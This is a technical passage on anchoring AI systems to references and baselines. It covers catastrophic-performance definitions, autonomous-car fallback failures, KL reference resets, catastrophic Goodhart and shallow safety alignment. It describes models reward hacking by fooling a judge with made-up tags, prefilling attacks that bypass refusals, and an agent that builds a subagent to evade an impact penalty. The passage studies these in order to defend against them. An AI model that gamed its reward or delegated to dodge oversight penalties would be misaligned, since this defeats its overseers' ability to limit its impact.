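Even a harmless inaction policy sets only a low standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes its baseline from what people would call good. The baseline is the value the designers can expect, by their own true preferences, if they never deploy the agent. An agent does more harm than good if it falls below this baseline, but matching it achieves nothing, and the result may still be terrible if the world was already heading for disaster. For example, a medical agent that performs no worse than no agent may let a patient die of a treatable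 illness.

To measure how bad a shortfall is, they add a second reference point, orthogonal value. It is the value of a world whose course has no connection to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, it might be a world of randomly placed blocks. Such a world is far worse than a city, but better than one that a malicious agent designed to be hated. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

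V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

At η = 0, the outcome is no better than it would have been without the agent, and at η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than a random one. A robot that breaks a vase has an η only slightly above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking has a single reference point, so it doesn't provide a way to distinguish a broken vase from a ruined city.

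Marklund and colleagues calculate the values for a 48-by-48 grid in which human activity has moved the world close to a good square and keeps moving it closer. Orthogonal value is 0 and baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from how good the world already is and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make.

These numbers show a weakness in the starting-state baseline. An agent that froze this world in its starting state would incur no impact penalty, but it would score only 4.1 and forgo all the later improvement. That is 47% of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. The grid's parameters are arbitrary, so the percentage has no wider meaning, but the same thing can happen wherever people would have kept improving things themselves.

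"No agent" is also different from an agent that stands still. Suppose hospital porters made 100 deliveries a day before the robots came, and the hospital then gave the porters other jobs. Had the robots never come, there would still be 100 deliveries a day, but if the robots stand still now, there are none. The inaction policy was once as good as having no agent, but it became worse when the hospital reassigned the porters. Anyone who claims that a system is no worse than no agent should state what situation they are comparing it with, including who would be doing the work.

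### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too. According to Fortune (2024), it stopped, then began to pull over with her pinned underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her.

The car could respond to a collision by making an emergency stop or by pulling out of traffic. According to Cruise's published account of an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over. A mapping error contributed, because the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane and had no better place to go. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car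 had also failed to detect where the woman was. Cruise hired Exponent and released a redacted version of its report, though the findings matched Cruise's internal analysis and reflected poorly on the company.

Pulling over is safe only from states in which nobody is under or beside the car, and the car was not in such a state. Proving that the manoeuvre follows its planned path perfectly would not have helped, because the decision module chose between two fallbacks using an incorrect classification.

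If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in 1,000. A collision classifier that is right 99% of the time is not nearly accurate enough to establish that. After a collision with a person, the car should stay where it is until independent evidence, perhaps from a remote operator with a view beneath the car, shows that it can move.

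The test that would have caught this combines each fallback with each mistake that could trigger it:

1. List every fallback and the facts that must hold for it to be safe, such as an empty space beneath the car.
2. For each fact, find out which sensor or classifier establishes it. If none does, the fallback relies on luck.
3. In simulation, make each classifier wrong on purpose and record what the chosen fallback does.
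4. When two fallbacks are available, prefer the one that does less damage if the classification is wrong.

The incident also shows that outsiders can struggle to learn that a fallback has failed. Cruise hired a law firm and filed its findings with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the following morning, but in meetings with several agencies that day the company relied on a video to show it and did not mention it aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of those meetings from seeing the video properly. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company recalled its software in November. Anyone judging a claim about a fallback should ask for records that cover each activation until the scene is clear, because a record that ended at the first stop would have shown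 the Cruise car behaving correctly.

### When every car stops at once

Stopping and staying put would have been the right choice for the Cruise car, but it isn't always harmless. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stalled driverless cars operated by Waymo. Traffic can usually get round one stationary car, but many of them can block fire engines and ambulances, which people need more during a power cut.

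A power cut, a network failure or a faulty software update can trigger the fallback controllers in a whole fleet of vehicles at once. A safety proof for a single vehicle doesn't cover this, because it treats each takeover as a separate event. Engineers who estimate a fleet's risk the same way may assume that takeovers are independent.

Fallbacks that ask a person for help are especially vulnerable when many systems need help at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, each car needs two minutes of a remote operator's time every five hours. That is 100 requests an hour, enough to keep between three and four operators busy. If a citywide event makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company gets 6,000 requests an hour and needs 200 operators. With fewer, the queue grows and the cars wait in the road. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator would have the same problem if many copies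 of it met the same new situation on the same day.

Tests of a fallback should therefore include the whole fleet. In simulation, engineers can switch off the traffic lights, the mobile network or the map server, let every vehicle respond at once, and measure how long the main roads stay blocked. They can then use the result to decide how many operators they need or how many cars to allow on the road.

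## Keeping the reference up to date

A reference that passes every check at the start can still become unsuitable later. The policy may gain knowledge that the reference lacks, other people may change the environment, or a machine may run in conditions that its safety proof did not cover.

### How a fixed reference holds back training

A frozen reference model limits how much the policy can learn. In the earlier example, where response A gets a reward of 0 and response B gets a reward of 1, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives B 45% of the time. Once the policy reaches that point, further training won't improve it, even if B is the right answer.

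In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours, using programs to check its answers. As training went on, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrank.

That is odd because β was only 0.0001, but the k3 estimator may partly explain it. Suppose the policy samples a token that it now gives a probability of 0.0001 but that the reference gave 0.5. The ratio ρ is 5,000, so k3 is about 4,990 for that token. Multiplying by β gives a penalty of about 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer. Averaging over a long response dilutes such spikes, but they probably become more common as the policy moves further from the reference.

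An old reference can also harm performance. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its score on held-out problems peaked and began to fall, although its training reward kept rising. They then resumed training from the peak with a KL penalty. Performance deteriorated rapidly when they used the original base model as the reference. With the peak model as the reference, coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a coefficient of 1 prevented it by stopping the model from learning.

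Some tasks require a model to move away from its reference. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught models that reason in English to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai. The more the models used the new language, the further they moved from the reference, so the KL penalty slowed the change the researchers wanted.

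### When to reset

After a reference reset, the KL divergence drops to zero and the policy can move again. Similar methods came earlier. In 2023, Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed Elastic Reset, which periodically moves the policy back to an average of its recent weights. Gorbatovski and colleagues later applied reference resets to direct preference optimisation.

Liu and colleagues used their judgement to decide when to reset the reference, doing so when held-out scores fell or stopped improving. At each reset, they also cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Their first run ended with a sharp drop on programming problems, but scores rose again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. Over eight runs, the model gained about 15% on mathematics, 14% on programming and 55% on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers inside the required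 tags. Later runs also added new data, a penalty for responses that never ended and more samples per question. Even the cleanest comparison, between the first two runs, can't separate the effect of the new reference from that of clearing the optimiser.

Huang and colleagues use the reference as a source of examples and drop the KL penalty. For each question, the policy writes 15 responses and the reference contributes one correct response, which the trainer picks from four attempts. Generating text therefore takes about a quarter more compute. The training objective treats the policy and the reference as a mixture, so that the usual limit on step size doesn't restrict how much the policy learns from the reference's answer.

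One study compared keeping the reference fixed with resetting it every 80, 120 or 160 steps. Every version did better than ordinary training, and the versions with resets scored higher than the fixed one. With a second training algorithm, however, a fixed reference did about as well as one reset every 150 or 160 steps.

On a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried resetting the reference at every step. The model improved quickly and then became unstable, because a reference that always equals the latest policy no longer keeps the policy from drifting. Resetting at every step for the first 110 or 180 steps and then freezing the reference worked much better. Accuracy on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 37.0% to 48.1% on the 2024 test and from 28.1% to 34.5% on the 2025 test. The 2025 result is better evidence, because the researchers used the 2024 test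 to choose which checkpoint to report.

The choice of checkpoint matters too. Starting from the model at its peak led to a clearly higher final score than starting from a later checkpoint that had already declined. A team should therefore reset to the recent checkpoint that scores best on held-out tests, which may not be the newest.

Wang and colleagues reset the reference whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2. This suits a task that requires large changes, but it would be a bad rule for a safety anchor, because it would move the anchor when a high KL loss ought to raise an alarm.

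| Work | When the reference changes | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | When held-out scores fall or level off | 0.0001 |
| Huang and colleagues | Every 80 to 160 steps, or at every step and then never | No KL penalty |
| Wang and colleagues | When the KL loss exceeds 0.2 | 0.001 after the reset |

### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

The best controlled evidence is *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model as the proxy and a larger "gold" model as the true reward. They updated the reference policy every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

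| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models a great deal and made no real difference to the fourth. With direct preference optimisation, they changed win rates by less than two percentage points in either direction.

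Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference worked better than weakening the penalty, even though, in theory, k rounds of training with resets at strength β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. None of the weaker constant penalties they tried matched resets. They also kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/k in round k, so that both methods had the same optimum in every round. This decaying penalty beat a constant one but still fell short of resets. In another comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the run with resets had a significantly higher true reward.

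In their explanation, the gradient (the direction and size of the next update) grows sharply after each reset and the reward climbs. If training continues after the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks again, and so does the reward model's error on the policy's own text. The next round then starts where the reward model is more reliable. This fits their finding that 400 steps between resets gave a better trade-off than 200, although 400 took too much computation to use throughout. It may also help explain why resetting at every step worked badly for Huang and colleagues, though their method and reward were different.

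### Gradient regularisation as a replacement

If small gradients are what makes resets work, a trainer can aim for them directly. Gradient regularisation maximises

J(π) − γ ‖∇J(π)‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights and γ sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the second term, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses and compares the two. In one mathematics experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because writing the responses took 7.4 seconds.

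The method favours broad plateaus of reward over narrow peaks. Ackermann and colleagues argue that narrow peaks are suspicious. If adding a few brackets to an answer greatly raises its score, the proxy is probably wrong, since the answer's true quality has barely changed. They prove a version of this for continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so the support for language models is experimental.

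The table gives win rates on general instructions (AlpacaFarm) and accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Either a program or another language model checked the GSM8K answers.

| Test and model size | No anchor | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
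| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

The figure fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In the smaller model's runs, the policy fooled its judge with extra brackets and made-up tags, even though the judge had the right answer.

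Gradient regularisation performed best in every comparison here, but the AlpacaFarm results show that resets don't always beat an ordinary KL penalty. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with other reward models, resets did better than the KL penalty with the most accurate one. The mathematics tests are a little unfair to the KL penalty because the researchers did not tune its strength, or that of gradient regularisation, for them.

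The larger problem for a safety case is that gradient regularisation has no reference, so it doesn't limit how far the policy moves from a tested model. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it may favour a broad region where the proxy is wrong. If a reward model overrates every kind of flattery, for example, there is no narrow peak to avoid. The method is a promising defence against one kind of reward hacking, but a team that adopts it still needs another way to preserve trusted behaviour.

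### How drift accumulates over resets

Resets have a price, which follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/β), and the next round starts from the result. After n rounds at the same β,

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference. Take β = 0.5 and the usual A and B, and add a faulty response C that the original reference produces once in a million times and the proxy scores at 3. The table shows the optimum after each round, with a reset between rounds.

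| Round | A | B | C | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.02% | 0.41 nats | 0.41 nats |
| 2 | 13.8% | 83.7% | 2.5% | 0.44 nats | 1.77 nats |
| 3 | 0.8% | 37.7% | 61% | 1.64 nats | 8.65 nats |

With a fixed reference, C would stay at 0.02% however long training lasted. With resets, the share of the good response B at first nearly doubles, as the team wants, but C then takes most of the probability. The training log shows almost no sign of this in the second round. The divergence from the latest reference is 0.44 nats, about the same as in the first round, although C has become 100 times more common. The three logged divergences add up to 2.5 nats, less than a third of the actual divergence from the original reference.

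A team that knows how many rounds it will run can raise β to compensate. Three rounds at β = 1.5 have the same optimum as one round at 0.5. Ackermann and colleagues in effect did some of this for the smaller Pythia model, searching for the best β between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets and between 0.03 and 0.08 without them. But each further round weakens the pull toward the original reference again, so a run that continues for as long as scores improve has no fixed limit on how far the policy can drift.

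Their higher true rewards are consistent with the example, because a real run may never sample C in the first round, and because they measured average quality, which is a poor measure of rare harmful responses.

### Keeping the first model as a fixed check

The simplest safeguard is to keep the original model after a reset and continue measuring the policy's distance from it. This takes one extra scoring pass over text the policy has already written. In the example, a cap of 1 nat from the original would stop the run during the second round. The cap has to be strict, because a response the original gives one time in a million could come up as often as 16% of the time from a policy 1.77 nats away.

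The team can also score handwritten acts, as in the earlier check of the reference. After the first round, a sample of 1,000 responses would not include C more than three times out of four, but scoring C with both models would show that it had become about 250 times more likely.

The original model can also stay in the objective. Suppose the trainer charges β₁ per nat from the latest reference and β₂ per nat from the original. If the latest reference is the original times exp(c × reward), the next round's optimum has the same form with

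new c = (β₁ × old c + 1) / (β₁ + β₂)

Over many resets, c settles at 1/β₂, the optimum for a single penalty of β₂ against the original. The recent reference affects only how fast the policy gets there. With β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.25, c approaches 4, the value after two rounds in the table, so C never exceeds 2.5% and B never exceeds 84%. The penalty against the original therefore restores the limit on total drift, but it also limits how much the policy can learn.

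A reset also makes an untested model the trusted reference. Before each reset, a team should repeat the tests that the original reference passed, including those for refusals and warnings, and compare the results with the original's. Comparing only with the previous reference would miss gradual losses. If refusals of a certain kind fall by 5% per round, no single comparison looks alarming, but after ten rounds about 40% of them are gone.

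### Baselines that age and baselines that forget

The same choice arises with impact penalties. A starting-state baseline becomes outdated because people keep changing the world. If nurses move five things a day in the hospital ward, the ward differs from its starting state in up to 150 places after a month. The robot is penalized for all of these differences and can reduce the penalty by putting the furniture back.

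The stepwise inaction baseline is updated at every step, so it never goes out of date in this way. But it also includes every earlier change, even damage the robot caused. Suppose a shortcut saves the robot 0.5 units of reward per trip but scrapes the wall, for a penalty of 0.3. The robot is penalized only once per scrape, so it gains 0.2 each trip. After 200 trips the wall is ruined, and the baseline for the next trip is a corridor with 200 scrapes. Under an inaction baseline that started before the first trip, each scrape would add another 0.3 penalty at every later step. With even one step remaining, the total penalty would be 0.6, more than the shortcut saves.

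A hospital could combine a stepwise baseline with an older record of the ward, just as one can combine a recent language model with the original. The baseline would guide the robot from moment to moment, and once a month someone would compare the ward with the older record and decide which changes to accept.

### A safety certificate for a dry road

A fallback controller's recoverable region can become outdated within seconds. In the earlier example, the car travels at 20 m/s and its fallback controller must take over at least 45.7 m from an obstacle, assuming braking at 5 m/s². If rain cuts the braking to 3 m/s², the car can still cover 4.04 m and reach 20.4 m/s in the last decision period, and it then needs 20.4²/(2 × 3) = 69.36 m to stop. The takeover gap should therefore be about 73.4 m.

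If the decision module still uses the dry-road figure, the fallback controller brakes as designed from 45.7 m, but the car hits the obstacle at 11.2 m/s, or about 40 km/h. The proof contains no error, but its assumption of a dry road no longer holds.

| Braking available | Takeover gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 45.7 m |
| 4 m/s² | 56.1 m |
| 3 m/s² | 73.4 m |
| 2 m/s² | 108.1 m |

If engineers always assumed the worst road conditions, the fallback controller would take over 108.1 m from every obstacle, even on a dry summer day. To avoid this, the decision module needs a region that changes with the conditions.

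### Building the recoverable region during operation

Jäger and colleagues published a method for this in October 2026. For their delivery robot, the condition that changes is how sharply the path bends. A state from which the fallback controller can recover on a left-hand bend may be hopeless on a right-hand one. Besides the stored regions for different curvatures described earlier, they record in advance the longest time that any recovery takes. The decision module then builds the current region while the robot drives:

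1. Estimate which curvatures the robot could meet during that longest recovery time.
2. Select every stored range that overlaps with them.
3. Keep only the states that appear in all the selected regions.
4. Apply the usual switching condition to the resulting region.

On a straight stretch, the module has to satisfy only a few ranges, so the learned controller has more freedom than it would with a single region for all paths. For the car, the stored ranges could be levels of braking. The takeover gap would be 56.1 m if the sensors could establish that braking was between 4 and 5 m/s², and 73.4 m if they could only narrow it to between 3 and 5 m/s².

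The method depends on a correct estimate of the conditions. The robot calculates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on its path. Using five points on either side follows sharp bends well but is sensitive to noise, which causes needless takeovers. Using 30 smooths out the noise but can underestimate a sudden bend, so the module selects the wrong region. The real robot used 30. Road grip would be harder to estimate, because a planned path shows the next bend in advance, whereas a car may detect a wet patch only when it brakes. The stored regions also cover only the ranges engineers chose beforehand. If those ranges went no lower than 3 m/s² and the car reached ice, no stored region would apply.

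The fault tests show what happens when the calculation leaves out a condition. As an intermediate step between the idealised simulation and the real robot, the researchers ran the reversed-steering test in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, on a gently curving circular track. The table gives the two fallback controllers' largest distances from the path.

| Look-ahead | Slower fallback | Faster fallback |
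|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1.94 m | 3.28 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.64 m | 1.69 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.09 m | 1.22 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.70 m | 0.81 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.46 m |

These results suggested that half a second was enough, but the real robot still broke the 1 m limit three times at that setting. Both fallback controllers were available each time, and the researchers traced the problem to switching directly to the faster one mid-recovery.

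The module had kept its region up to date for curvature, but it had no stored ranges for wheel slip. The 0.75-second look-ahead that finally proved long enough came from trials on particular surfaces, and wetter pavement or worn tyres could make it too short. An operator can catch this by recording how the robot slows and turns whenever the fallback controller acts, and can take the robot out of service for new tests when the measurements fall outside the range seen in the original trials.

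## Testing whether the learned policy can exploit the reference

A safe, up-to-date reference can still fail to make the policy safe. An anchor measures one particular distance from the reference, and training favours any behaviour that earns a high reward while keeping that distance small. Testers therefore have to look for unsafe behaviour that barely increases the distance.

### Huge rewards at almost no KL cost

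In the earlier examples, the policy came to produce the faulty response C most of the time, which put it many nats from its reference. But if the flaw in the proxy reward is severe enough, a policy can raise its average reward with only very rare faulty responses, and its KL divergence from the reference stays close to zero.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the rewards of the reference's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any level of proxy reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy exceeds that level while staying within that divergence. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than every exponential function e^(−at) with a > 0.

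Suppose the reference has a 1/t² chance of earning a reward above t, for any t ≥ 1, so its average reward is 2. The table shows what happens if a policy makes the highest rewards more common and otherwise copies the reference. The last column gives the largest gain that the same KL divergence would allow if the reference had a light tail instead, with an e^(−t) chance of a reward above t.

| Rewards made more common | Chance under the reference | Chance under the policy | KL divergence | Gain in average reward | Largest gain with a light tail |
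|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 nats | 20 | 0.15 |
| Above a million | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 20 | 0.017 |
| Above a trillion | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 nats | 20,000 | 0.0008 |

The proof uses the same construction:

1. Pick a threshold t, and raise the chance of a reward above it from p to c/t.
2. Each of these responses earns more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average.
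3. The KL divergence is at most (c/t) ln(1/p). With a tail of 1/t², ln(1/p) is 2 ln t, which grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. With a tail of e^(−t), ln(1/p) equals t, and the limit stays at c.

Such a policy behaves the same as the reference in nearly every response. Its proxy reward becomes very large, but its true utility stays at about the reference's level unless true utility is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Comparing occupancy measures doesn't prevent this if the comparison still uses KL divergence, although a chi-squared divergence would detect the change (its value is 100 at both of the lower thresholds).

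A KL budget doesn't prevent it either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses and how often and how severely it cheats. Once the average reward is large, the policy loses less by lowering quality than by cheating less often, so they expect true utility to end up near the reference's level.

With a fixed penalty per nat, the outcome is less certain. The formula for the best policy no longer applies, because its normalising sum Z is infinite. The policies with tiny divergences are only one family of policies that score highly, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing, which could allow real improvement.

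### Checking the tail of a reward

The opposite result holds when utility and error are light-tailed and independent of each other. If utility also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

Independence is the weak point, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors are twice as spread out as quality itself and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores nevertheless come from those middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises expected quality beyond one standard deviation above average. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but it is one standard deviation.)

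To see which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which have 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 short texts by a chat model, a more realistic reference. All the results looked light-tailed except the larger model's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which is very little reward for that much divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both models are small and old by current standards.

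These findings do not explain why Gao and colleagues found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are dependent, so responses with large errors tend to be bad. If so, a light tail rules out catastrophic Goodhart but not ordinary reward hacking.

A team can run a rough version of this test by sampling from its reference and measuring how quickly high scores become rare. With a tail of 1/t², doubling the threshold always divides the count by four. With a tail of e^(−t), doubling the threshold squares the probability, so one in 100 becomes one in 10,000. A flaw that appears once in a billion responses would not show up in such a sample, so the team also needs an adversarial search.

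Pass-or-fail rewards, such as those from software tests, are bounded, so they can't cause catastrophic Goodhart. Bounding other rewards also prevents it but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. If the designer bounds its reward, the agent may have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### What an average divergence hides

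Even with a bounded reward, a policy can change a great deal in a few places while its average divergence stays small. Safety training often works this way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) summarises the best-known source for this finding, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), as showing that a safety-trained model differs from its base model almost entirely in the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest follows because models tend to continue as they began. An attacker can get round this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of a compliant answer and letting the model carry on.

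*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. Once a refusal has started, the base model can already finish it, so training has little to correct at later positions. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, the gradient on the correct token's score has size one minus the token's probability. An opening token with probability 0.1 gives a gradient of size 0.9, while a later token with probability 0.99 gives one of size 0.01.

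A policy that copies such a reference perfectly has a KL divergence of zero and is just as easy to prefill. Training can also remove the refusals without changing the average KL divergence much. Suppose the reference refuses 99% of harmful prompts, always starting the refusal with its first token, and complies in full whenever it starts any other way. A new policy always starts by complying and is otherwise identical. Suppose also that one training prompt in 1,000 is harmful and that responses are 500 tokens long.

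| Measurement | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Average per token, all prompts | 0.000009 nats |
| Average per response, all prompts | 0.0046 nats |
| Average per response, harmful prompts | 4.6 nats |
| First token, harmful prompts | 4.6 nats |
| All later tokens, harmful prompts | 0 nats |

The policy has lost every refusal, yet its average per token is about 2,000 times smaller than the 0.02 nats from the harmless style change described earlier. Only the measurements on harmful prompts reveal the problem. The earlier inequality for rare behaviour requires the whole-response figure, while the per-token figures show where the change happened. A team that doesn't know which prompts matter can sort them into many groups and report the worst group, but this misses any kind of prompt that nobody included.

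Recent papers on safety training provide methods that a team could use to compare a policy with its reference. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) calculates the average divergence at each token position k:

KL(k) = average over responses of KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

where y_<k is the response so far. The paper does this separately for safety prompts and general ones. Its trained model differed from the base model throughout its responses to safety prompts but hardly at all on general prompts. A single average over both sets would have blurred the two results together.

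The measured divergence also depends on the comparison model. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions grows during the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. Both versions differ sharply from the base model from the first token onwards because the base model starts answering at once. Someone who compared only the aligned version with the base model could mistake this difference in format for a difference in safety.

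Much of a measured divergence may have nothing to do with safety. In *EOPSA* (2026), which compares a student model with its teacher, safety-critical words made up 29.0% of the candidate tokens and 48.3% of the total divergence. These tokens diverged about 2.3 times as much as the others on average, but style still accounted for more than half of the total. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also corrects for position by subtracting from each word's average divergence the average for the positions where the word occurs, so that a word doesn't look important merely because it tends to come early.

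Divergence also doesn't show whether the policy has become safer or more harmful than the reference. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) treats an even spread of divergence across a response as evidence of deeper alignment, and supports this by showing that words such as "illegal" and "unethical" become more likely throughout. That second check is needed because a model that had become more harmful at every position could produce the same spread. A team should therefore read responses at the points of greatest divergence, and retest harmful prompts with compliant openings already filled in.

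### Evading an impact penalty through a subagent

An impact penalty can fail when another machine acts in the agent's place. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a gridworld with an agent and, nearby, the parts for a second robot. The agent earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent itself could reach a red button, which stands for a power the designers want to limit.

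Under a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent can avoid the penalty altogether:

1. It assembles the second robot, the subagent. Its own shortest route to the red button stays the same, so it incurs no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the agent's goal.
3. It switches the subagent on. For those two turns the subagent can't affect the agent's route, so there is still no penalty.
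4. From then on, the agent does nothing. Its action is the same as the baseline action, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

In a shorter post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong points out that the last step works against every distance measure in a world without randomness.

Inaction rollouts help because they predict what the subagent will do while the agent stands still. From the moment the agent creates the subagent, the penalty then works like one with an inaction baseline. The penalty still has a gap, because its calculation assumes that the agent could head for the red button at any time but treats the subagent as a part of the environment whose behavior is fixed. In one layout, the agent must take a long detour to stay at least eight squares from the red button and avoid a penalty. The subagent can walk right past the button without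 a penalty, because that doesn't bring the agent any closer to it.

This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could order the subagent to press the red button, its attainable reward would rise and it would incur the penalty. Giving up control therefore turns a ban on gaining the power to press the button into a ban on pressing it, which leaves the subagent free to become very powerful.

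A penalty on losses is harder to evade with a subagent. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty. Armstrong therefore concludes that, with an inaction baseline, relative reachability still works but subagents mostly defeat attainable utility preservation. Counting only losses has a drawback, though, because in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds the agent left its off switch alone only when the penalty counted gains.

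Subagents are the clearest case of a general problem. Any penalty based on what an agent could do later gives it a reason to restrict its own future actions. In the same gridworld, an agent that made itself unable to turn could walk straight past the red button without penalty.

A reply to the shorter post argues that better auxiliary rewards would solve much of this. The example works partly because only the agent gets credit for pressing the red button, and partly because the subagent never presses it. A designer could instead reward reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. A rollout with an active subagent would then differ from one without it, and the agent would be penalised for building it. Armstrong answers that a penalty isn't enough, because the agent will still build the subagent if every other useful plan is penalised more. That seems right, so a designer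 has to compare whole plans rather than just check that building a subagent is penalised.

Another option is to measure facts about the world instead of the agent's abilities. With an inaction baseline, it makes no difference who caused a change. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal that uses billions of such facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The facts are hard to choose and weight. In one of their examples, an agent's actions disturb the Earth's orbit very slightly. Over a billion years, this displaces so much mass that killing every human would count as a trivial impact by comparison.

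Armstrong argues from constructions in imaginary worlds and assumes an agent clever enough to plan them. But a software agent can create a subagent without spare parts, by starting another program or scheduling a job for later. Testers can therefore have an agent do the same task twice, once directly and once through a subagent. If the outcome is the same but the penalty is lower with the subagent, the agent can avoid some of the penalty by delegating.

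### Who defines the null action

Under a stepwise baseline, the null action never incurs a penalty, so whoever defines it also decides what counts as impact. For example, if a payment agent's null action lets scheduled payments go out, stopping a fraudulent payment counts as impact, but letting it through doesn't.

A company that runs such an agent may also have a reason to choose a convenient definition. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses this for insurance contracts that charge for each action with outside consequences:

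toll = risk of loss after the action − risk of loss after the safe default

The safe default serves as the null action. The contract fixes it in advance, and the operator can't change it after seeing the toll. It must keep the intent of the original action while committing the operator as little as possible to the outside world. For example, the safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the safe default for deleting a database table is logging the proposal.

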